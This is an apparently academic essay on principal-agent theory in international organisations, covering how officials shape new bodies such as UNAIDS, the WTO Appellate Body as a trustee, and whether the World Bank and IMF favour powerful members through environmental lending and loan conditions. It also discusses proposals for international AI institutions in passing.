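The model begins with a shock, such as an epidemic or an oil embargo, that existing organisations are badly placed to handle. A leading government, or a coalition that can act over others' objections, can then leave things as they are, design a new organisation alone, or bring in officials from an existing one. If it designs alone, it gets the rules it wants but may build an organisation that does not work, and this risk grows with the complexity of the problem. Officials who have run an organisation know more about what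 works. But they are no help if they want to move in the opposite direction from the government, because any change would then make one of them worse off.

A government that brings in officials from an existing organisation to help design a new one must decide how much discretion to give them. The officials then decide how much effort to make. They would rather take part than be left out, but good design takes time and staff away from their own organisation, and the new body may become a rival. If they attend the meetings without really trying, the government does no better than it would have done alone. In the basic model, the government cannot punish them afterwards, so it has to make the work worthwhile in advance. It can do this by giving them discretion, because officials have more reason to build a good organisation if they can shape it to their liking.

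Johnson and Urpelainen predict that officials' discretion can increase as they disagree more with the government, if the officials want less change than the government does and the work takes them a lot of effort. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the present arrangement is at 0 on a scale of change and the government wants a design at 10. Officials lose one point for each unit between the outcome and their preferred position. They lose another 5 points if they make the effort, but if they don't, the new body fails and the outcome stays at 0.

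Officials who prefer 7 are now 7 units from what they want. A design at 10 would leave them 3 units away, a gain of 4, which is too little to justify the effort. A design at 9 would leave them 2 units away, a gain of 5, which is enough, so they will do the work if the government gives up one unit by accepting 9 instead of 10.

| Officials' preferred position | Furthest design (up to 10) they will work on | What the government gives up |
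|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | None | No agreement |

The government has to concede more as the officials' position approaches the present arrangement. At 4, even the officials' ideal design would gain them only 4 points, less than the 5 points their effort costs them, so no amount of discretion would persuade them to work. The government will make concessions only if it expects to do worse alone. If effort cost the officials only 1 point, those at 6 would work on the government's own design. Officials at 12 would too, since they want more change than the government and already have a strong reason to help.

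The AIDS agencies disliked the proposed change, and they would have lost their programmes in a merger. Donors first threatened to cut the agencies' funding, but nobody believed the threat because the new body would need each agency's contacts and knowledge. The donors then settled for a compromise in which the agencies' staff would design a single organisation, UNAIDS. The staff at first wanted to choose its board themselves. The final board has 22 rotating seats for governments, permanent seats for the sponsoring agencies and five places for civil society representatives, who had never before had seats on a UN body's governing board.

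A Dutch official complained that the agencies' staff were "too powerful". Yet the donors got the single organisation they had asked for, and they had granted the discretion on purpose. By Hawkins and colleagues' definition, such discretion is not slack, although governments may regret its results for a long time.

Two other cases each relax one of the model's conditions. After the 1973 oil embargo, officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) helped governments design the International Energy Agency. The officials largely agreed with those governments and had little to lose, but still won their secretary-general the right to nominate the new agency's head. In the Caribbean, officials from the UN's environment programme wanted stronger action on marine pollution than the United States did. The United States paid about a third of the programme's budget, and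 the Reagan administration proposed to stop paying. It eventually made a smaller cut, and the 1983 convention omitted the specific targets the officials wanted. Officials who want more change than their largest funder have less bargaining power, because they will probably help anyway.

Johnson and Urpelainen also examined how 180 randomly selected organisations began. Governments alone had created 64 per cent of those that serve mainly as forums for discussion, but only 23 per cent of the highly technical ones. Officials from existing organisations had substantial influence over the design of 3 per cent of the forums and 21 per cent of the technical organisations. That share works out at about 25 per cent for the ordinary organisations in between, so officials' influence differs clearly only between forums and the rest. The data do not measure what officials wanted or what the work required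 of them. The more surprising claim, that opposition can earn officials more discretion, therefore depends mainly on the UNAIDS case.

Unlike rational-design theory, Johnson and Urpelainen's argument implies that some of an organisation's rules will favour the officials who helped to write them. It would lead a researcher to look for provisions such as permanent board seats for the AIDS agencies and the OECD's right of nomination.

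### Bodies chosen for independent judgement

Sometimes governments need a decision-maker who will not follow their instructions. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, starts from a distinction by the political scientist Giandomenico Majone. Governments may delegate a task to save effort, in which case they want a faithful agent. They may also delegate to make a promise believable, and a faithful agent can't do that, because nobody will trust a promise that a minister can cancel by instructing the agent.

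Alter calls the independent decision-maker a trustee. Governments choose a trustee for its personal or professional reputation, let it use its own judgement, and ask it to act for somebody other than themselves. Alter takes three sources of authority from Barnett and Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004): moral standing, expertise and the impartial use of rules. A judge who visibly gave in to a government would damage the reputation that made the appointment worthwhile, and might prefer being punished to giving in. A decision that governments dislike is therefore not automatically slack. The trustee can defend the decision by showing that it had the right to decide and that the decision served the purpose for which governments gave it that right.

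Her main examples are international courts, including the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court. WTO rules let a government restrict imports temporarily when a sudden increase threatens serious injury to its producers. An older trade agreement requires the increase to result from unforeseen developments, but the newer agreement on these "safeguards" omits this requirement. In a dispute over Argentine restrictions on footwear, the Appellate Body ruled that the requirement still applied. It then used the same reasoning against American restrictions on lamb from Australia and New Zealand.

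The United States clearly did not want the ruling. Its negotiator, Mickey Kantor, had threatened to walk out of the original talks unless the agreement preserved American trade laws. American critics accused the judges of inventing obligations, but the government removed the restrictions nine months early, at a cost of $42.7 million. When Alter wrote, WTO members had not replaced the judges over the case, cut their budget or rewritten their mandate.

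Alter also complains that principal-agent theory is too flexible to test. Some of its supporters argue that the European Union's court is obedient because its judges serve fairly short terms and need reappointment. Others argue that it is independent because governments can change European rules only unanimously. A researcher can therefore attribute a ruling that pleases governments to the judges' fear of punishment, and one that displeases them to the leeway the theory allows agents. Alter acknowledges that her few cases, chosen because they were hard for the theory, cannot prove the trustee argument in general.

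Supporters of principal-agent theory reply that governments still control appointments and budgets. Alter accepts that governments can influence a court by choosing its members, but thinks the international process gives judges some protection because each country nominates its own candidates, so no single state can fill a court with its supporters. Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, tested the principal-agent argument on appointments to the Appellate Body. An early version of their introduction, quoted in *The Politicization of the Appellate Body Nomination Process* (2011), describes a deeply political process in which governments screen candidates for their views on issues the governments care about.

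Governments can also block appointments, as the United States did to disable the Appellate Body. Hillman's *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* recounts how the United States refused in 2016 to let the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang serve a second term. In 2017 one judge's term expired, another resigned and a third was due to leave in December, while members could not agree on how to fill the seats. *You're Fired!* (2022), which draws on 22 interviews with WTO officials, government representatives and experts, follows the dispute through Donald Trump's first presidency. It concludes that powerful states are able and willing to use the controls a court's design gives them.

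WTO members disagree on whether the Appellate Body should be their agent. Van Damme (2017), in *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, reports that a limited number of members consider it one and deny that it has all the powers of an international court. These members' interests do not necessarily match those of most members. Governments can therefore disagree about whether a ruling exceeds the Appellate Body's authority.

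If judges act as trustees, they will sometimes rule against the strongest member even when it may punish them, which realists would not expect. The lamb ruling fits the trustee argument. The American blockade also supports it, since the United States would have had little reason to disable a court whose judges were already obedient. But the blockade also exposes a weakness in the protection that Alter described. Requiring broad agreement on new judges stops any one country from packing a court, but it also lets a country block appointments until the court has too few judges to work.

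## Has responsiveness been tested or only assumed?

The lamb ruling is useful evidence about the WTO's Appellate Body because the United States had made clear what it wanted years before the judges ruled. Without such a record, a researcher may have to infer what governments wanted from the rules they wrote or from their lack of complaint. A finding that the organisation did what its members wanted would then be partly an assumption.

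The strongest version of the critique extends Alter's complaint about research on the European Union's court to every kind of organisation. On this version, no record of decisions could count against principal-agent theory, because researchers can explain obedience by states' control or the organisation's anticipation of their reactions, and disobedience by poor supervision or discretion that states chose to grant.

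This charge combines three complaints, made by different critics: researchers rarely measure members' wishes separately from results, they assume that closer control means less slack, and they assume that organisations serve the purposes for which governments founded them. Answering one complaint may not answer the others.

### Where the wishes come from

Sometimes a definition settles whether an organisation is its members' agent before anyone tests it. Alter notes that principal-agent theorists have posited that delegation itself makes governments principals and the organisation their agent. Lawyers may instead define international organisations as independent. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which proposes a new international AI organisation, defines such bodies as having at least one organ "with a will distinct from that of its members". An AI inspectorate would therefore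 be an agent under the theorists' definition and have a will of its own under the lawyers' from the day it opened, before its staff had visited any sites.

Researchers can also infer members' wishes from an organisation's rules. In *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations*, Jankauskas (2021) lists several assumptions that he thinks principal-agent researchers leave untested, including that founding rules reflect the interests of the members, especially the powerful ones. This assumption can mislead. A researcher who relied on it would conclude from the agencies' permanent seats on the UNAIDS board that donors wanted those seats, although the agencies' own staff had designed the organisation.

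Gutner and Thompson describe a tradition which holds that when an organisation acts independently, governments either intended it to or carefully limited how far it could go. That may be true of many organisations, but a researcher who assumes it will interpret even an open quarrel between staff and member states as a form of obedience.

Proposals for AI bodies also rest on guesses about what governments want, since the bodies do not exist yet. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* argues that no single country can escape the changes AI will bring, and infers that states "will probably wish to cooperate sincerely". It also notes that states have generally been cautious about sharing information on technologies this important. If governments wanted both cooperation and secrecy, an inspectorate would have to choose between them whenever it asked to see a data centre's records.

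### Does control reduce slack?

The deterrence formula implies that staff will comply more as the chance of detection rises, but this follows only if they would rather do something else. Jankauskas argues that researchers have taken that conflict for granted, although some studies have found officials who concentrate on their organisation's tasks and have no political agenda to hide. He also says researchers have relied on a few famous cases, mainly the European Union, the World Bank and the IMF, and usually studied them one at a time.

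For his dissertation, Jankauskas drew on interviews with more than a hundred officials, government representatives and outside experts. He concluded that relations at the World Food Programme rested on trust. Staff tried to balance the members' competing wishes, and members supervised them informally, an arrangement he calls stewardship. He also found that organisations with similar formal controls differed widely in how far members used them, so counting those controls may be a poor way to judge how closely members supervise an organisation.

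Comparisons between organisations can also mislead, because members have most reason to supervise the staff they distrust. Suppose two secretariats each make a hundred decisions. Without supervision, staff at the first would depart from members' wishes 40 times, but members suspect this and watch closely, which cuts the number to 20. Staff at the second would depart only 10 times, and members, who trust them, hardly look. A researcher who saw only the final figures of 20 and 10 might conclude that supervision makes staff disobey more, even though it halved disobedience at the first secretariat.

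In *More Control*, Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill tested the assumption in eight organisations and found that it held in some but not others. The assumption can therefore be tested, but such a comparison needs some evidence of what staff would have done if left alone.

### Does the purpose explain the work?

The third complaint applies more to functionalists than to principal-agent theorists. Functionalists explain an organisation by the benefits its founders expected, so they can easily assume that it provides those benefits. Barnett and Finnemore think scholars paid little attention to whether organisations do what their creators intended because the scholars had borrowed economic theories of why organisations exist. More recent research has the same gap. *When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* describes the assumption that organisations exist to address cross-border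 problems as conventional, and notes that nobody had systematically explored whether their decisions track changes in those problems.

Keohane warned against this inference in 1984, so not all functionalists make it. It is more tempting for people designing new bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals into seven models by what each body would do, such as building scientific consensus, coordinating regulation or enforcing restrictions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also compares possible AI bodies with existing organisations that perform similar functions, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Such comparisons help designers see which tasks a new body could take on, but they do not show how well existing organisations perform those tasks, or for whom.

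Some writers on AI have noticed the difficulty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that if governments nominate the experts for a scientific panel on AI, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the panel will have no discipline as robust as climate science to protect it from political interests. A Lawfare article examines disputes over Iran, Syria and Russia at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and argues that anyone who wants an "IAEA for AI" must take account of the difficulties those bodies have faced. This is close to the critique in international relations, but the article is about the inspectors' limitations, not whether anyone has measured what member states want.

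### Four ways to agree

Even if researchers knew what members wanted and found that an organisation usually did it, they would still have to explain why. For example, the hypothetical inspectorate might double its visits to one country in a year when most members wanted it to.

The council may have ordered the extra visits, which would be direct control. Or the director may have added them without an order, expecting trouble from the largest funder if the number stayed the same, which would be anticipation. The inspectors and the governments' advisers may also have trained in the same laboratories and learned to worry about the same kind of factory, so that they would agree regardless of who could dismiss whom. Finally, satellite pictures may have shown new buildings at a suspicious site, and governments and inspectors may both have reacted sensibly to them.

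A researcher could separate some of these explanations by asking what would happen if the members changed their minds while the pictures stayed the same. The number of visits should fall under direct control or anticipation, but not if the inspectors were acting on their training or on the pictures. Distinguishing direct control from anticipation is harder, because the researcher would need to know whether the director planned the visits before hearing from any government. Internal drafts might show that.

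Inspectors can also influence member states. Many governments have no satellites or nuclear engineers of their own and form their opinion of a country after reading the inspectorate's briefing. The inspectors might therefore appear to obey members whom they had persuaded a month earlier. Comparing the visits with the members' later speeches could not rule this out.

### A hundred decisions

An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters. An organisation makes 100 decisions, each with two options. In 80 of them, the members' wishes and the mandate call for the same option, and the staff always choose it. In the other 20, they call for different options, and the staff follow the members' wishes in 6 and the mandate in 14.

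| | Decisions | Staff do what members wish | Staff do what the mandate requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes and mandate agree | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wishes and mandate differ | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 94 |

Members' wishes and the mandate agree in 80 of 100 cases, so staff who simply followed the mandate, without asking what members wanted, would still do what members want 80 per cent of the time. Only the 20 cases where the two disagree can show which one the staff follow, and in those the staff followed the members 30 per cent of the time. A researcher who measures only wishes will report 86 per cent agreement overall, which makes the organisation look like an obedient agent.

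The total of 86 would not determine that figure if the staff sometimes departed from both standards. They could have followed the members in all 20 disagreements but, perhaps through carelessness, in only 66 of the other 80 decisions. The rate in the disagreements would then be 100 per cent, so a total of 86 is compatible with anything from 30 to 100 per cent.

Twenty cases are also too few to prove much about how the staff would behave in the next twenty, though they suggest a lean towards the mandate. If the staff had decided each disagreement by tossing a coin, they would have sided with the members six times or fewer in about 6 per cent of such samples. And if the largest funder took an interest only in those six decisions, the staff gave way to it on all of them.

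### The World Bank's environmental loans

Nielson and Tierney argued that governments can use their tools of control to correct an organisation that has strayed. They tried to test this responsiveness by examining reforms and lending at the World Bank between 1980 and 2000, focusing on the Bank's treatment of the environment. In the 1980s, for instance, a road project in the Brazilian state of Rondônia opened the Amazon rainforest to settlers, who cleared large areas and brought diseases that killed indigenous people.

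They sorted the Bank's loans into five categories: traditional projects such as dams and roads, agriculture, finance, social projects and the environment. *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*, a summary from Nielson's university, BYU, gives the main results. Traditional loans made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998 social and environmental projects had become the most common types, and environmental projects later reached 17 per cent of the projects the Bank financed. Lending improved significantly after 1985 and 1992, when leaders of the US Congress threatened to withhold money from the Bank.

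This is better evidence than one would expect from the critique. The threats from Congress were public and came before the change in lending, so Nielson and Tierney did not have to infer American wishes from the loans. Nielson told BYU that the environment had low priority until the 1970s, and that for a long time the Bank was "just doing what its member governments demanded". He may be right, but the environment's low priority is weak evidence that governments demanded what the Bank did. They might have objected to many of the Bank's dams if anyone had asked them.

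The threats are mainly evidence about one member, the United States, whose influence on the Bank particularly interested Nielson and Tierney. Countries that wanted loans for roads and power stations were also members, and some may have preferred the old portfolio. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the Bank responded to American pressure than that it responded to its members as a whole.

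The effect of the threats is also hard to separate from that of other events. Rondônia and similar disasters had led activists to form groups and protest at the Bank's meetings. In 1992 governments met in Rio de Janeiro for the Earth Summit, and an independent review led by Bradford Morse and Thomas Berger criticised the Bank's part in the Sardar Sarovar dam scheme in India. Bank staff who read that review had reason to change their lending whatever Congress did. Congress may have acted for the same reasons, in which case the damage itself would partly explain why lending changed after Congress applied pressure. With only two turning points, the timing cannot show how much each cause contributed.

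Tamar Gutner criticised the study in 2005 in *World Bank Environmental Reform*. Nielson and Tierney replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005). They report that she regarded principal-agent theory as the most promising general approach to international organisations, but doubted that their model was new and objected to their methods and data. They defended their contribution and offered solutions to the questions she had raised. Both sides therefore still favoured the theory, but they disagreed about whether this evidence supported it.

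Gutner also published *Explaining the Gaps Between Mandate and Performance* that year, which covers the same reforms but, as its title suggests, judges the Bank against its mandate. The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same loans, because the Bank could move a long way towards what Congress wanted and still fall well short of its own environmental commitments.

The criticism of the data was fair, because a loan's category is only a rough guide to how the money is spent. A $200 million loan for a dam might include $30 million to protect the surrounding forest. Classifying the whole loan as a traditional project leaves out that $30 million, while classifying it as environmental overstates the Bank's environmental spending by $170 million. Tierney himself later co-wrote *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?* (Powers, Roberts and Tierney 2009), which argues that the budgets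 of individual projects give a more accurate picture of environmental spending than project descriptions or portfolio totals.

Better budget data would improve the measure of what the Bank did, but it would not fill the larger gap in the record, which is what the Bank's other members wanted.

### A framework or a prediction?

Defenders of principal-agent theory can reply that it is a framework for asking who granted authority, who can take it back, and what each side wants and knows. On this view, the theory does not need to predict obedience, which is the claim the critics attack. It yields conditional hypotheses, such as that staff will depart further from members' wishes when members disagree among themselves. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that the theory "does not imply any particular assumptions about the preferences of the actors".

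Lindemann, in *When Do International Organisations Slack?*, does not assume that organisations always try to escape control. He expects slack to depend on how much distance the rules put between staff and members, and on whether the organisation's head arrives with a political agenda and has the standing to pursue it. One of his examples is the WHO's alerts about SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Johnson and Urpelainen go further in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*. They predict that officials can gain discretion by disagreeing with governments, which contradicts what most principal-agent theorists had expected. These researchers would have no reason to contradict one another if principal-agent theory could explain every outcome.

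The defence is strongest against the complaint about control. If supervision is claimed to reduce slack only where staff want something different from members and members can punish them, an organisation with little supervision and little slack does not refute the claim. But the researcher has to name these conditions before looking at the case. Adding trust to the explanation only after NATO or the IMF has failed to fit protects the theory from contrary evidence. The defenders have not always kept to their own rule. Jankauskas points out that the same chapter by Hawkins and colleagues describes a "natural and perhaps inevitable conflict of interest" between principals and agents.

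The defence is adequate but incomplete on the founding purpose. Principal-agent theorists measure staff against what the principals want, so they can leave open whether the organisation still serves its original purpose. But the problem returns if they use the founding agreement as evidence of what the members want today, as researchers short of other evidence will be tempted to do.

The complaint about unmeasured wishes still stands despite this defence, because researchers must know what the principal wants to test any hypothesis about slack, conditional or not. A more careful theory makes that knowledge more important. Testing Lindemann's claim about ambitious directors, for example, requires evidence of what the director wanted before taking office and what the governments wanted at the same time.

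### What a sound test needs

The researcher should record what members want before the organisation acts and before its staff brief the members. Instructions to ambassadors are the best source, although governments may keep them secret for decades. Speeches and parliamentary debates are easier to find but less reliable, because a minister may publicly demand an inspection while privately hoping it never happens. The researcher also has to choose whom to study. Jankauskas suggests studying governments to learn why they delegate, but the ambassadors on the executive council to learn how they supervise staff from day to day.

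The test should then focus on cases in which the strongest member and the majority want different things and the mandate requires something else again. Such cases are rare, so a researcher should be slow to assume that staff behave the same way when there is no such conflict. At the World Bank, a useful case would be a period in which Congress lost interest in the environment while dams and roads continued to damage it. If environmental lending then fell, that would suggest that American pressure had sustained it. If lending held up, the staff may have come to believe in it, or earlier reforms may have made it hard to reverse.

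Researchers need separate measures of the mandate and the underlying problem. For the mandate, they could ask lawyers to judge what the founding agreement required in each case, without telling the lawyers what the staff decided. For the problem, they need a figure that the organisation did not produce, such as satellite estimates of lost forest. An organisation that compiles its own statistics can appear responsive to a problem just because its staff count more of it in years when they do more about it.

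## Do the World Bank and the IMF follow their most powerful members?

Congress threatened the World Bank's funding twice, which is too few cases to show how much American pressure changed its lending. Loan conditions provide hundreds of cases to compare. A condition is a policy change that a government must make to receive a loan, such as passing a banking law or ending a fuel subsidy. Staff negotiate new conditions for every loan, so if they favour a powerful member's allies, those allies should get easier conditions than other countries in similar trouble.

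A loan's conditions give the lender its best chance to change a country's policies, and they can oblige the borrower to do things its voters dislike. The World Bank attaches them mainly to policy loans, which make up about a quarter of its lending and go into a government's general budget instead of paying for a particular road or school. The government normally has to act before the Bank's board approves the loan, and staff rarely waive a condition, so a country with a short list of conditions was actually asked to do less.

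### Fewer conditions for America's friends

Clark and Dolan (2021), in *Pleasing the Principal*, examined the Bank's policy loans from 2005 to October 2018. They measured each borrower's closeness to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly, using the votes that the State Department reports to Congress as important. They used a statistical model to place countries on a line according to these votes, then measured the distance between each borrower and the United States. The model accounts for changes in the assembly's agenda, which can make two countries agree more or less often even when their views stay the same.

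They then compared each country with itself, asking whether it received more conditions after a year in which it had voted further from the United States than usual, and allowed for debt, inflation, war, elections and other influences. A country whose voting moved one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) away from the United States received about 5 per cent more conditions, covering about 10 per cent more policy areas. The whole range of voting, from the closest country to the most distant, corresponds to 30 per cent more conditions and about 60 per cent more policy areas. If the closest country had eight conditions, the most distant would have ten or eleven.

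The result for policy areas is firmer than the result for the number of conditions. Some economic figures were missing for many borrowers, so Clark and Dolan estimated them. When they dropped the incomplete cases, which removed over 40 per cent of the data, voting still predicted the number of policy areas but no longer clearly predicted the number of conditions. The same happened when they allowed for differences between individual years. They give reasons for preferring their main method, but the result for the number of conditions depends on these choices, so it deserves some caution.

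Other kinds of closeness made no clear difference. Countries that received more American aid did not get shorter lists, and neither did countries with a seat on the Bank's board. Temporary members of the UN Security Council did not get shorter lists either. This is more surprising, because the great powers want the votes of the ten countries that hold these two-year seats, and a member could offer its vote in return for an easier loan.

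Clark and Dolan considered whether Security Council members were saving their influence for the IMF, whose conditions are usually harsher. But about 60 per cent of the World Bank policy loans went to countries without an IMF programme, and Security Council members got no easier conditions on those loans.

### Anticipation or shared beliefs

Clark and Dolan conclude that the Bank's staff produce the pattern without any request from the United States. They interviewed staff and government representatives, none of whom remembered asking for weaker conditions or being asked for them. One had represented the United States on the boards of both the Bank and the IMF. Ambassadors had sometimes contacted this official about a pending IMF agreement, but the official could not remember any country asking for weaker conditions at the Bank.

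Those interviewed did think staff might hurry a loan for a favoured borrower. A government can complete only so many reforms in a few months, so a faster loan tends to come with fewer conditions. Staff might be anticipating the wishes of the United States, the Bank's largest financial backer, especially as the Bank's fund for the poorest countries depends on new pledges from donors every three years. Or they might trust the same governments that American officials trust. The Bank has its headquarters in Washington and traditionally an American president. US citizens made up a quarter of its staff between 2006 and 2015, while Indians, the next largest nationality, made up 6 per cent. Staff who shared American views would favour the same borrowers even if Congress had no power over the Bank's money.

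The best evidence that staff anticipate members' objections comes from the choice of loans they put forward. Congress has passed laws that oblige the American director to oppose certain loans. The director's vote alone cannot stop a loan, but Clark and Dolan cite research by Kristina Daugirdas, who found that the predictable American "no" affected which loans managers brought to the board. A former member of the American director's office told Clark and Dolan that Bank staff would know about these laws. Similarly, in Malis and colleagues' model, staff drop projects that they expect to lose.

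The interviews are weaker evidence. Clark and Dolan developed their explanation after seeing the statistical results. The main finding surprised every official they interviewed, which Clark and Dolan interpret as a sign that the influence is indirect or unconscious. But officials would be just as surprised if the effect were too small to notice, or if friendly countries needed fewer reforms for reasons unrelated to the United States.

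A sudden change in American policy towards one borrower would help distinguish the two explanations. Staff trying to please the United States would quickly adjust the next list, while staff acting on their own beliefs would not adjust it until they changed their minds about the borrower.

### What the conditions ask for

Counting a loan's conditions treats them all as equal. A 2017 loan to Serbia had only one condition, which required Serbia's privatisation agency to invite bids for at least 20 companies. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than 60, but many were loose, such as making progress on regulating public services.

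Clark and Dolan compared the most common words in the conditions for friends with those in the conditions for other countries. "Published" and "management" were more common in the conditions for friends, while "law" and "budget" were more common in the rest, which suggests that friends got softer terms. Other researchers have since built a more systematic measure of stringency and applied it to 3,641 loan agreements from 1995 to 2021, including ordinary project loans. They call a condition stringent if it requires a definite change that an outsider could check, and lenient if a government could satisfy it in many ways.

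The researchers gave a score of +1 to stringent seed words, such as "enact" and "privatize", and −1 to lenient ones, such as "facilitate" and "study". A computer program then scored every other word by how similar its usual contexts were to those of the seeds. With only two seeds, a word with a similarity of 0.6 to "privatize" and 0.2 to "facilitate" would score (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × −1) ÷ 2 = 0.2, which is mildly stringent. The researchers averaged the word scores in each sentence, then added up these averages to get a total for the loan. A Pakistani condition about ending power subsidies scored about 2, and a Kenyan one about who could attend a committee's meetings scored about −2.

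This method measures vocabulary, so an order to enact a trivial law may score as stringent. But it applies the same standard to every country, whereas a reader who knew which country was borrowing might not. The scores were not systematically related to the number of conditions.

The researchers then estimated how a loan's score changed with features of the loan and the borrower. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

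| Feature | All loans (1,891) | Policy loans only (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower votes one unit further from the United States | 0.16 (0.24) | −0.78 (0.69) |
| Borrower has a Security Council seat | 0.33 (0.42) | 0.70 (0.75) |
| Borrower's government depends on working-class support | 1.04 (0.40) | 2.25 (0.79) |
| Larger loan (logarithmic scale) | 0.32 (0.12) | 1.55 (0.34) |
| Borrower also has an IMF programme | 0.70 (0.27) | 0.11 (0.66) |
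| Approval in the last quarter of the Bank's financial year | −0.50 (0.23) | −0.46 (0.50) |

Friendship with the United States had no clear effect on the wording, and for policy loans the estimate is the opposite of what US influence would predict. Large loans came with stricter wording, probably because staff have more to lose if those loans fail. Wording was softer between April and June, when the financial year is ending and approvals jump. Staff apparently relax their demands to get loans approved before the deadline, although the estimate for policy loans alone is too uncertain to confirm this. Because the deadline is the Bank's own and falls every June, this is better evidence of a bureaucratic motive than Vaubel's "hurry-up lending" at the IMF, which could have reflected borrowers' needs.

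The result for governments with working-class support is harder to interpret. The researchers expected staff to consider these governments less committed to the Bank's preferred market reforms, and therefore riskier borrowers. American officials may distrust the same governments, so the stricter wording could partly reflect the shared beliefs that Clark and Dolan describe.

The table also does not rule out American influence on wording. Across all loans, the estimate for voting is compatible with effects from about −0.3 to 0.6 per unit of distance. The top of that range is larger than the effect of the June deadline.

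### How both findings can hold

When the same researchers counted conditions instead of using their stringency score, friends of the United States again received fewer. Their disagreement with Clark and Dolan therefore comes from what each team measured, not from which loans or years they chose.

One likely reason is that outsiders can easily count the conditions on a loan. The Bank's managers also set numerical targets. In 2012 they decided to reduce the typical policy loan from ten or eleven conditions to seven or eight. The board approves most loans without discussing them or the wording of their conditions. After 2012 the lists became shorter but their wording became somewhat stricter, possibly because staff were compensating for having fewer conditions.

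Staff may also drop the conditions that matter least. Suppose a draft loan has four conditions with scores of 2, 1.5, 0.1 and −0.1, which total 3.5. Staff remove the last two to speed up the loan for a country friendly to the United States. This halves the number of conditions but leaves the total at 3.5, so counting the conditions would show a large favour and scoring the text would show none, even though both measurements are correct.

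The friend in this example gets its money sooner and has less paperwork, but must make the same difficult reforms. If that is what usually happens, counting conditions overstates the United States' influence over borrowers' policies. Nobody has tested this by comparing draft loans with the final versions.

### Votes and conditions at the IMF

The IMF lends to governments in financial crisis, and a temporary seat on the Security Council seems to help them borrow with fewer conditions. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, studied up to 314 programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Programmes had about eight conditions on average, and those of temporary council members had about two and a half fewer, or roughly 30 per cent. The difference was clearest for actions that governments had to take before the first payment and for targets they had to meet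 to keep receiving money, and weaker for the range of policy areas the conditions covered.

Temporary seats on the UN Security Council provide a useful test because countries rarely get them for reasons connected with their World Bank or IMF loans. Regions nominate candidates, often in rotation, and a member must leave after two years. Large countries such as Brazil win seats more often, so selection is not random, but it depends less on friendship with powerful members than General Assembly votes do.

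The IMF's data record a condition again each time staff review it, so Dreher and colleagues divided the total by the number of quarters that a programme lasted. In a two-year programme, a budget target that staff check every quarter counts as one condition, but an action they check only once counts as an eighth of a condition. The average of eight conditions therefore understates the actual number.

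Dreher and colleagues infer that the IMF's main shareholders trade softer loan conditions for influence over the council. They did not observe this exchange, and IMF staff could have softened the terms without being asked. Still, the result fits the official's recollection of being contacted by ambassadors about IMF loans but not World Bank loans. A government's survival can depend on an IMF loan, so friendly governments have more reason to intervene. But the two studies cover mostly different years, so part of the difference between the organisations may reflect change over time.

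### One powerful member or five?

The United States may get its way at the IMF because other large members want the same thing. In *Master or Servant*, Copelovitch (2008) argues that the IMF is a case of common agency, in which the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) together act as its political principal. An earlier version of the paper covers loans to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003, and reports that the staff's freedom depended on how strongly these shareholders felt and how far they disagreed. Looking only at American wishes would miss the disagreements that give staff room to choose.

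More recent work adds to the doubt about American dominance. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, found a correlation of only −0.07 between a borrower's voting distance from the United States and the size of its loan. Voting distance therefore accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in loan size. This raw correlation ignores the borrowers' economies, so it cannot rule out American influence, but it offers little support for a theory that many scholars treat as settled.

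They then measured friendship by the treaties and international organisations that two countries had both joined. On these measures, countries further from the United States were sometimes more likely to start an IMF programme, and got larger ones. A country's average closeness to all five shareholders often explained the outcome as well as its closeness to the United States alone. Copelovitch and Powers conclude that the evidence for American control is mixed, and that such control depends on the other large members sharing American interests.

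They also point out that the United States can help a friendly country before the IMF acts, for instance by lending it dollars directly. A close ally that gets enough help this way may never need an IMF programme, and researchers who study only IMF loans will miss the favour. Treaties and memberships are also imperfect measures, because they change slowly and so identify old alliances better than governments that have recently become useful.

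### Companies and the Bank's projects

Groups within powerful countries do not always agree with their governments' foreign policy. In *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* (2018), Malik and Stone looked at what happens after the Bank approves a project, when it releases money in stages and its staff report on the results. Their research assistants read reports on 4,206 projects and scored each objective from 0 (no progress) to 4 (complete success). One project that aimed to raise primary school enrolment in Calcutta from 25 to 30 per cent scored 3 for reaching 29 per cent. Malik and Stone could then compare these scores with the staff's overall grade.

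They found that the Bank paid out more when a contractor was on *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's 500 largest companies. The difference was 2.7 percentage points of the promised money, after allowing for results and grades, and rose to 7.2 points when the contractor helped to manage the project. Staff also overrated projects with such managers by about a third of a point on a six-point scale. The projects did no better than others, so good work by the companies does not explain the extra money.

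Malik and Stone think the companies lobby through their governments. In their account, a firm asks a congressional office for help, the office passes the request to the Treasury, and the American director then makes an inquiry at the Bank. At each step, agreeing is easier than refusing. Consistent with this, the extra payments appeared for American and Japanese contractors but not for British, French or German ones. However, they have no direct evidence of these requests, and the difference between countries is less certain than it looks. For contractors with management duties, the British estimate was nearly as large as the American one but much less certain. Only about 2 per cent of the projects, or around 25, had a large company in that role, and fewer than ten had an American one.

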